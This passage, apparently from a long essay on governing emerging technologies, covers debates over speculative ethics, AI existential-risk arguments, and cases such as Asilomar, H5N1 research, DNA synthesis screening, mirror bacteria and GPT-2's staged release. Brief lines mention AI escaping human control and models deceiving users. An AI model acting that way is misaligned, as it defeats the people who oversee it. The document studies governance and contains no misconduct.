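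They disagree mainly about whether anticipation requires such knowledge. Guston's version does not, and Stilgoe likewise distinguished preparation from prediction in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies With Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*.

This addresses the objection about false prediction but not the one about attention, because a team still has to choose which scenarios to consider. Stilgoe's example was the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should kill. He called it an extremely convenient issue for engineers and philosophers to discuss among themselves when the subject was self-driving cars. He was more interested in what sort of transport system the cars would create and who would control it. The example supports Nordmann's premise that attention is scarce, but the neglected questions were also about the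 future, so choosing better scenarios would have helped more than giving them up.

### The assumptions behind papers on AI catastrophe

The same dispute now concerns AI. Bareis and colleagues cite Nordmann's 2007 paper in their review of claims about existential risk from AI, and one of them, Reinhard Heil, had commented on Nordmann's paper before it was published. For the review, they searched two databases of academic literature, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI".

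The search found 233 publications. Removing 45 duplicates left 188, and a check of the abstracts reduced these to 110. The reviewers excluded another 29 while reading, mostly because existential risk from AI was not their main subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

The reviewers found that many authors defined AI by comparing it with humans, often using games or benchmark tests as evidence of progress. A considerable proportion associated loss of control with consciousness, sentience or autonomy, without showing how a machine would acquire them. Many offered dates or probabilities, and one concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers think such figures make guesses look objective. Almost no paper discussed the chips, electricity, investment and politics on which AI development depends.

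The reviewers turned these findings into a set of questions for anyone reading a claim about AI catastrophe. In shortened form, they are:

- Does the evidence of progress come from games and benchmarks, and does the author describe machines as if they were people?
- Does the argument depend on consciousness or a similar property, and what would show that AI had acquired it?
- Does the author present the catastrophe as something people can calculate, and on what assumption about growth?
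- Does the argument take account of money, materials, ownership and regulation?
- Who is speaking, and what do they gain from the attention?

These are good questions to ask of sceptics too. A company that wants to avoid regulation, for example, gains if people dismiss the danger.

The reviewers conclude that these AI futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The reviewers rarely report how many of the 81 papers made a given assumption, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 20 or 60. A weak argument for a danger also doesn't show that the danger is absent. For example, a system could presumably escape control without being conscious, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without being aware of anything.

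The choice of sources is a more serious problem. The reviewers used the two databases because they expected indexed journals to have stricter standards, though they acknowledge that earlier scholars had found most of the debate outside peer-reviewed publications. This choice excluded preprints and the technical reports of AI companies and research institutes, where much of the experimental evidence appears. Their search terms would also miss an engineer's study of whether a model deceived its users if the study never mentioned extinction.

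The finding about material limits shows the effect. A month before the search, the research institute Epoch AI had published a long report on whether power supplies, chip production and shortages of data would stop AI models from growing before 2030. This was the kind of analysis the reviewers found missing, but it was not in a journal. Their findings are therefore a fair criticism of one part of the academic literature, but not good evidence about the whole case for concern. The review also ends in September 2024, so it can't take account of what AI systems have done since.

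Stilgoe made a related case in a 2024 *Science* editorial, "Technological risks are not the end of the world". The title fits his general view that the people who define a technology's risks tend to do so in ways that suit themselves. If a few experts describe the main risk as extinction, questions about who benefits from the technology can seem minor. That is a good reason to involve more people in defining the risks, but it doesn't settle how large any of them is.

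### Price on the burden of proof

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

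Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss an existential risk, because wrongly dismissing one could lead to everyone's death, which is worse than taking a false alarm seriously. Emergency departments and criminal courts also try to avoid the worse of two errors. An emergency department would rather examine many people with harmless chest pain than send home one who is having a heart attack, and a court would rather acquit some guilty people than convict an innocent one.

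He suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The comparison is only an illustration, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Still, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, so the limit is not absurdly strict.

Nordmann thinks people who want action on a threat should first produce evidence that it is real, as those who wanted action on global warming did. He objected when Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested in 2006 that opposition to cognitive enhancement might come from an irrational preference for the way things are. He thought they were making people justify refusing to prepare for an unknowable future.

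Price's hospital example suggests a way to reconcile the two rules. Doctors test almost everyone with chest pain because the test is quick and cheap, but they need much better evidence before operating because surgery is dangerous. Similarly, a small chance of catastrophe can justify research and monitoring, while a ban or worldwide surveillance would need a stronger case. Price is mainly arguing about when to take a risk seriously, and on that he seems right. But without a further condition, his rule would require taking seriously every doomsday that anyone could imagine. His advice to listen to experts partly supplies that condition. He points out that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell are among those giving the warning, and acknowledges that other major figures disagree.

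### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) reconstruct and assess three objections that critics have made mostly in the popular media. They note that scholars had seldom examined these objections rigorously.

The distraction argument is Nordmann's premise about scarcity applied to AI. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as discrimination and the power of large companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this partly empirical claim in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The result counts against the idea that each person has a fixed amount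 of concern. The experiments didn't measure effects on research budgets or parliamentary time, which are limited.

The argument from human frailty is that the danger lies in people's weaknesses rather than in AI itself. People might, for example, trust a machine too much or use it to hurt each other. This may well be true, but it changes the remedy more than the size of the risk. Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability also depends on human failings, since somebody must be willing to cause mass destruction, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

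The checkpoints argument is that people can wait for clearer evidence because they would have many occasions to intervene before AI could cause a disaster. This depends on the checkpoints working, and Price's account of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how one can fail. On the day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers first recommended a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

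The *Challenger* launch had a clear checkpoint, and the people with the relevant knowledge used it, but they lacked the power to stop the launch. For AI, people would also need to recognise the last safe moment to intervene, which may be hard if the warning signs are ambiguous.

### Brain implants and smart drugs

One of Nordmann's examples has since become much less speculative. In 2006, lawyers and data-protection experts met in Germany to discuss whether brain research might threaten the privacy of thoughts. Nordmann cited the meeting as a case of foreshortening. He also quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. According to these, paralysed patients could send a computer 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

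Nordmann was right to distrust the extrapolation, because two data points aren't enough to tell whether the rate was growing linearly or exponentially. Linear growth would have let patients produce about 22 letters a minute in 2020, while continued growth by a factor of 20 every four years would have brought them to the speed of speech in about 2013.

But he also claimed that no existing trend led to speech-like communication of thought, because nobody had settled what a thought is. Engineers have since built devices that decode speech without settling that question. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary speech. In 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. They also tested a safeguard in which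 the device did nothing until the user thought of a password. Such devices still require surgery and a cooperative patient, so secret mind-reading remains speculative.

The lawyers who met in 2006 were therefore not foolish to start early, and some preparation had already proved useful. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information people obtain from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete data that a consumer headset had collected from a former senator. The headset couldn't read his thoughts, but debate about a far-off technology had helped to produce a rule that applied to it.

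The implants are relevant mainly to Nordmann's first premise. They show that a scenario can deserve attention even when forecasters get its date wrong, and that a philosopher can also misjudge what is credible. At least in this case, they weaken the premise about scarcity too, because attention to the future problem helped with a present one.

The debate over drugs for cognitive enhancement has mostly faded. In the 2000s, many ethicists discussed what society should do if healthy people could take pills to become cleverer. They worried that students and workers would feel forced to take them, or that only the rich could afford them. Some of the drugs were already used to treat conditions such as attention deficit disorder, but the idea that they or their successors would greatly improve a healthy mind was speculative.

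The evidence since then has disappointed enthusiasts. In a 2023 experiment, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers three of the best-known drugs and a placebo on different occasions, and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. On the drugs, the volunteers worked longer and made more moves, but packed less valuable sets of items on average. There is still no pill that makes healthy people much cleverer, but some students still take these drugs, so questions about side effects and fairness remain.

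This case supports Nordmann's second premise, since scholars spent years on a prospect that came to little. In *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, Racine, Martin Rubio and colleagues (2014) were already asking what speculation had contributed to the debate. But nobody has shown what those scholars would have studied instead, so the size of the loss is unknown. Roache could also reply that her rule never justified so much attention to smart drugs. If the drugs had worked, their effects would have appeared gradually and regulators could have restricted them, so waiting for evidence would have done fairly little harm.

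## Synthetic biology and dangerous biological research

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists decided to act on recombinant DNA before they had any evidence of harm, whereas regulators of smart drugs could wait for evidence. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody had yet done the experiments the group feared most. According to Sundaram, their leader, the biochemist Paul Berg, later recalled that there were "no concrete data" on health risks, but also "no data absolving the planned experiments of any risk". In a letter to *Science*, the group asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until they could meet to discuss them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

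### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts about 150 people, mostly American scientists, along with 16 journalists and representatives of companies and government agencies. A few lawyers and one bioethicist also attended.

Over three days the participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. The lowest-risk experiments needed only good laboratory practice, while the highest-risk ones needed special facilities. The participants also relied on biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they recommended postponing some experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over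 the following years as the work came to look safer than people had feared. The guidelines were corrigible in Collingridge's sense, since they began strict and were easy to loosen.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and human gene therapy off the agenda. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many participants worried about weapons, but they feared an alarmist overreaction and justified the omission by pointing to the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent three respected scientists to the conference, while planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had treated recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means"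 and left out the purposes of the research.

Scholars still disagree about whether Asilomar was an act of responsibility or a way to avoid regulation. There is good evidence of self-interest. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers present, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers warned the scientists to take the lead, or "there would be others who would step in". *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) is an account from one of four non-scientists whose job was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them if an engineered organism escaped and caused harm. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none.

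But the moratorium began seven months before the lawyers gave their warning, and it delayed work that the signatories wanted to do. They probably had both motives. The more serious objection is that the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided how dangerous the experiments were. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked a panel of local residents to examine it. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, so the scientists may have had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

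Asilomar became the standard example of scientists governing themselves, and AI researchers met there in 2017 to draw up the Asilomar AI Principles. Different groups took up the questions the original conference had left out. Scholars of responsible innovation examined the purposes of genetic engineering, while specialists in biosecurity (protecting dangerous organisms, materials and knowledge from theft and misuse) dealt with weapons.

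### Human practices at SynBERC

Synthetic biologists try to build organisms from standard pieces of DNA. In 2006 NSF funded an American centre for this, the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), whose director, Jay Keasling, wanted "to make biology easier to engineer" (Oye 2012, *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*). Much genetic engineering then depended on craft knowledge that people could gain only through long training with experts, and the centre hoped to make that knowledge unnecessary. Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist who worked on policy for SynBERC, points out that the need for craft knowledge was also among the most significant barriers to making biological weapons.

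The centre therefore faced a difficult question about its purpose, which the social scientists on its staff could raise. Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, led a programme he called "human practices". He wanted social scientists and biologists to define problems together from the start, which the Human Genome Project's ethicists had not been able to do.

The collaboration broke down. By 2011 Rabinow had lost the leadership of the programme to Drew Endy, a bioengineer. Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett described the experience in a 2012 book, *Designing Human Practices*. On their account, the biologists had little interest in working together on ethics and security, and expected the social scientists to provide a service, such as reassuring the public. The engineers reportedly found the group's work too abstract to use.

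Rabinow and Bennett were describing their own dismissal, so their account warrants some caution, but it is plausible given how the centre worked. Unlike the visiting scholars in socio-technical integration research, Rabinow questioned the aim for which NSF had funded the work, and he had no control over the money.

### The British dialogue and the American commission

In 2010 two British funders, EPSRC and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, published the results of a public dialogue on synthetic biology with about 160 participants. Participants mostly supported the research, but with conditions. They wanted scientists to be able to answer five questions: what the purpose of the work was, why they wanted to do it, what they would gain, what else it would do, and how they knew they were right. A safety review would normally cover only the last two.

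In 2012 scientists, companies and officials published a UK roadmap for synthetic biology, with responsible research and innovation as one of its five themes. Claire Marris and Jane Calvert, two social scientists who helped write it, explained in a 2020 article that they had used the language of responsible innovation to raise wider questions, but that the process narrowed their contribution. The roadmap still treated innovation as a route to economic growth and public doubt as an obstacle. It also helped win government funding for the field. The dialogue and the roadmap clearly came from responsible innovation, but they seem to have influenced how British scientists talked about synthetic biology more than which projects received funding.

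In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that it had made a bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. In response, President Obama asked his bioethics commission to study the implications. That December the commission proposed "prudent vigilance", under which the government would keep assessing risks and benefits as the field developed and restrict research only where it had reason to. Dozens of campaigning groups objected because they wanted a moratorium.

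Prudent vigilance is a reasonable answer to the control dilemma if someone monitors the technology. The commission made 18 recommendations and asked the government to report publicly on its progress within 18 months. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, then tracked that progress on a public scorecard. The center found work under way on many of the recommendations, but the government had completed hardly any. The commission could only advise, and it closed in 2017.

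### How iGEM reviews student projects

"Human practices" outlasted Rabinow's programme as a requirement of the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams from around the world build synthetic biology projects. Teams must consider how their work might affect other people, consult some of them and show the judges how this influenced the design.

iGEM combines that requirement with security review. Millett (2018), in *Governing emerging biotechnology*, describes three programmes, for human practices, for safety and security, and for responsible conduct, each with its own committee of experts and former competitors. A team tells the safety committee what it plans to use and how its members have trained. It may work freely with organisms and parts on an approved list but needs permission for others. No team may test or release its project outside a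 laboratory.

iGEM changes its rules when a project exposes a gap in them. Some teams began to work on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population much faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Rules written for ordinary laboratory organisms were inadequate because a small escape could spread widely, so iGEM began requiring special permission for such work. Bouchaut and Asveld (2025), in *Responsible and safe innovation in education*, suggest that the competition can serve as a testing ground for regulators, since students often try new ideas before official rules exist for them.

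Bouchaut and Asveld taught the methods they describe to teams at Delft University of Technology, so they are not neutral judges. They accept that iGEM's focus on safety and security may be too narrow, but defend it by arguing that students can act on safety through design and can't do much about economic injustice.

Responsible innovation and biosecurity worked together at iGEM, probably mainly because students want places and medals, and iGEM can take these away from teams that break the rules. SynBERC's social scientists had no such power over Keasling's laboratories. However, iGEM also spreads skills, which Oye regards as a security risk in itself, and it has no authority over former competitors.

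### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered to spread between mammals. NIH had funded both projects. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods, because the full papers could be an information hazard. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted a year.

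The advisers changed their minds in March after seeing revised papers and hearing more about the benefits. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

The review came too late to be much use, because the viruses already existed by the time anyone outside the projects considered the danger, and the only remaining decision was how much to publish. Later American policies moved review earlier. From 2012 funding agencies had to review certain experiments on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and in 2014 universities took on part of the reviewing. Later that year the government stopped funding some experiments on influenza and two other viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them, though only a handful of projects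 went through that review. A single policy to replace these arrangements was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year and was approved on 20 July. It bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. It also bars them from funding life sciences research in countries of concern. Before an agency can fund a project that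 might meet the definition, an independent body must advise that it doesn't.

Earlier rules depended largely on a list of known pathogens. The new definition depends on consequences, so it can cover unlisted organisms, but it is harder to apply. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, calls the policy a "single, clear standard" in a summary of the same title. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will make the rules more confusing. One example of a significant consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and competent virologists could easily disagree about whether an experiment might lead to that.

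Researchers first judge for themselves whether their proposals raise concern. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises none, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit in any year. Other officials may still catch it, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy has not settled the dispute over gain-of-function research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such research, approves of the policy and reads it as forbidding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) quotes concerns that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The article gives mid-November 2026 as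 the expected effective date. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 remains in force until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews.

These steps came almost entirely from biosecurity. The independent body works much like the panel at the SPICE stage gate, but its members will be officials and experts, including some in ethics. EPSRC's panel asked whether the SPICE team knew what the public thought, whereas the American policy only encourages each university to put members of the local community on its own review committee. Scientists did raise the question of purpose, which a member of the British dialogue might also have asked. In a 2014 paper, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that researchers should not create such viruses if safer studies could provide similar benefits.

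### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments used to control dangerous pathogens mainly by guarding the samples. That became less effective once companies could make DNA to order. In 2006 reporters from the *Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA, and none of the companies they approached flagged the order as suspicious.

The companies responded by agreeing to screen both the requested sequence and the customer for each order. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. According to Oye, the reporters had also approached iGEM's president, Randy Rettberg, who was suspicious and later said he would have reported them to the FBI if he had known more about its procedures. If he had reported them, there might have been no article, and the industry would have had much less reason to act.

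Oye thinks regulators and scientists probably would not have developed these controls without such shocks. This is awkward for anticipatory governance, because people could foresee the danger before the article appeared, but foresight alone had not led to the controls.

American screening rules gradually became stricter until 2025. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a framework under which federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. This was a sensible way to give soft law some force, because suppliers that didn't screen would lose customers.

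Trump's 2025 order also told the science office to revise or replace this framework within 90 days. By June 2026, more than 400 days had passed without any clear sign of a replacement, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). Legis1 (2026) reported that in July the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether one existed. ASPR still promises one in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. The July policy on pathogen research did not replace the framework.

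Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that had passed an outside test of their screening by January 2026. Her organisation, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, is the successor to SynBERC. The field had earlier been reluctant to discuss security with an anthropologist, but it was now drafting security rules. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's maximum civil penalties as $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

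A law requiring screening would address the main weakness of voluntary screening: a dangerous customer needs only one careless supplier. Careful companies pay for checks that careless ones avoid, so companies that already screen are among those with the most to gain from compulsory rules. An American law still couldn't bind a foreign supplier that sold only to customers outside the United States.

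### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed units to build its DNA and left-handed ones to build its proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* against making one.

In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues judged that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and escape many of the natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Some of them had hoped to do so themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

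"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be allowed, that funders refuse to support it, and that governments consider controls on a few of the steps leading to it. The paper supported continued work on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs and can be produced without mirror bacteria.

The scientists at Asilomar had also acted before anyone was harmed, but they expected containment to work. Adamala and colleagues considered the same safeguard, engineering bacteria to depend on something not found in nature. They rejected it because evolution or human error could defeat it, and someone else could remove it. They also asked for a wider discussion than the one at Asilomar, involving governments, industry and the public.

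They would forbid mirror life unless compelling evidence showed that it was not extraordinarily dangerous. This applies the strong precautionary principle where it works best, since people would lose little by going without mirror bacteria. The evidence of danger is indirect because the organism doesn't exist. Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers question alarms and moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, adds that British science advisers see uncertainty in both directions, because a reversed structure could also make some kinds of infection harder. These uncertainties are good reasons to study the immune response to mirror molecules, which researchers can do without making a mirror bacterium.

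RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains why prudent vigilance would not be enough. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the report finds that adaptive governance offers little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. The report recommends that the United States start early on slow measures such as legislation and treaties. It also recommends openness, and early cooperation with China in particular, because other countries could not trust a secret programme.

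The warning about mirror life came from biosecurity and from the scientists who might have done the work, but the response has borrowed from responsible innovation. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the science and how it might be governed, and further conferences have followed, most recently in Singapore in September 2026. The participants have mostly been specialists. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, note that few other people have heard of the subject and propose that governments explain it to them. That would be useful, but it differs from asking people what they think, as the British funders did in 2010.

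Parker and colleagues also wrote that governments had not yet set out policy responses. But three days before they published, the White House had released its policy on high-risk research, which includes a footnote counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. In 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US government awarded nearly $4 million in grants for work towards mirror cells. It has now adopted the scientists' advice that funders should refuse to fund such work, though the footnote doesn't mention the earlier steps that the scientists wanted governments to consider controlling. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that there is no established way to decide which of those steps to restrict.

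The ban also applies only to recipients of federal money, as the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA did. The government acknowledges in the policy that it would need legislation to stop dangerous research by everyone in the United States. Until Congress passes such a law, a company that takes no federal funding could try to build a mirror bacterium without violating the policy.

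## Artificial intelligence

Governments can stop much of the research on mirror bacteria by refusing to fund it. They have far less of this power over artificial intelligence (AI), because companies build the most capable systems with their own money. An AI system also has so many uses that its developer can't list the likely effects in advance, the way an applicant might for one nanomaterial. Miles Brundage worked on this problem of predicting effects for several years, mostly before any AI company had a policy on catastrophic risk.

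### Responsible innovation applied to AI

In 2016 most writing on the social effects of AI dealt with one application at a time, such as military robots, and offered little to researchers working on anything else. Brundage's *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* (2016) proposed that all AI researchers consider the social consequences of their design choices, reflect on why they chose a particular application or theoretical problem, and talk to the public about what people want from AI and need to know about it. Brundage later also asked how developers could prevent harmful uses and cooperate to publish their systems responsibly.

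In his 2019 dissertation, Brundage graded AI governance poorly on all four dimensions of responsible innovation. On anticipation, he pointed to a 2005 collection of essays about the next 25 years of AI that mentioned neural networks only in passing, though they dominated the field within about a decade. He didn't expect anybody to have predicted this in detail, but he thought people should have treated it as plausible. AI researchers disagree about the future, as climate researchers do, but AI had no equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares climate researchers' scenarios and assumptions in a common framework.

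His evidence on reflexivity came from a survey in which AI researchers wrongly believed that their colleagues shared their views on how soon certain advances would come. On inclusion, he compared the White House's 2016 workshops on AI with a NASA-supported public forum on asteroids. The White House workshops were mostly lectures and questions. At the NASA forum, a representative group of citizens learned the basics, explored scenarios and questioned experts about a choice the agency had to make.

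On responsiveness, Brundage used the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute drew up with AI researchers and others at its 2017 conference. The 23 principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues. One is that the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Hardly anyone would disagree with this, and a researcher could endorse it without changing how they work. More specific rules were easier to apply, but people ignored them. In 2011, a group convened by EPSRC proposed that robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines. But some years later Saudi Arabia gave honorary citizenship to Sophia, a robot whose makers presented it as having interests of its own.

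Brundage's main contribution to responsible innovation was his argument about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread through most of the economy and make other inventions possible. The same language model can write a poem, a computer program or propaganda, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the decision to publish the model matters much more than it would for something like a new solvent.

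Cooperation is important too, since one developer achieves little by withholding a system if another publishes something equivalent. Brundage asked which of two standard games from game theory best describes a race between AI developers. Suppose two companies can each wait for better safeguards or rush ahead. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 4. If both rush, each gets 2. A company that waits while its rival rushes gets 0. The result depends on what a company gets by rushing while its rival waits:

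- If it gets 5, the game is a **prisoner's dilemma**. Each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, so a promise to wait needs somebody to enforce it.
- If it gets 3, the game is a **stag hunt**. Each company prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait, so reliable information about the rival may be enough.

Nobody can measure these payoffs for real companies, but the distinction is useful because the two games have different remedies. Outside inspectors could solve a stag hunt by showing each company what the other was doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the inspectors would also need the power to impose a penalty.

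Two other explicit applications came from public institutions. One was the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that combined neuroscience with computing and ran from 2013 to 2023. Its ethics and society team included philosophers and a foresight group, and the Danish Board of Technology organised public discussions for it. In 2018 the team published an opinion on dual use that covered political, security and intelligence uses of brain research as well as weapons. The team was closer to the science than the Human Genome Project's ethics programme had been, but its opinions were still only advisory.

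The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, adapted EPSRC's four verbs into guidance called CARE and Act. It asks project teams to consider context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes, positionality and power, engage inclusively, and then act responsibly and transparently. "Positionality" means how a person's background affects what they notice. The guidance helps public bodies decide whether to use an AI system, but companies building large models are not obliged to follow it.

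When companies talk about "responsible AI", they usually mean fairness, transparency and accountability in systems that people already use or soon will. A responsible AI team at a recruitment firm might check whether its software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and whether a rejected applicant can find out why. A scholar of responsible innovation would also ask why the firm wants to automate hiring and who gains from it. The fairness work addresses real injustices and is easier to test, but a company could do it very well and still have no plan for a model that could help somebody cause a catastrophe.

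### Publication, impact statements and grants

OpenAI tried a new approach to publication in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce disinformation or spam, so in February it released only a version about one-twelfth the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. According to Brundage, OpenAI staged the release to avoid an irreversible mistake and to learn from how people used the smaller versions.

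OpenAI learned from a survey by Cornell researchers that people found the full model's text more credible than text from the version released in May, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.07 out of 10. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. Other developers were also more careful for a while. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their model GROVER in stages, and Salesforce published a long defence of its decision to release its model CTRL. Before this, AI researchers had generally published without feeling any need to explain why.

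But OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 model by only nine months, and two graduate students published their own copy in August, before OpenAI released it. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, as many researchers said at the time. The method worked partly because GPT-2 came in several sizes and the large ones were expensive to train. Brundage acknowledges that it would be less useful for a new algorithm, which a reader could copy from the paper.

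In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements and found that they covered subjects such as privacy, labour and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were about the effects and who would be affected. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all of that year's papers and concluded that the conference needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

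NeurIPS gave authors little incentive to write good impact statements. It had told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and they wrote the statements after finishing the research, when they could change little except the wording. As with EPSRC's risk registers for nanotechnology, authors had to describe effects on society but lost nothing by doing it badly. In 2021 the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist.

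Stanford University required researchers who won certain AI grants to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they received the money. The researchers described their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel of academics from several disciplines could ask for improvements. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported on its first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, and its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use. All the researchers surveyed were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

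That 58% is encouraging, but only about two dozen people answered, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also judging a process that controlled their funding. Every proposal eventually received its grant, so the first year shows that the panel could improve projects but not that it would stop one. Still, unlike impact statements, the review came before the research and was a condition of funding. However, it doesn't cover companies, which don't need Stanford's approval to train their models.

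### How a frontier safety framework works

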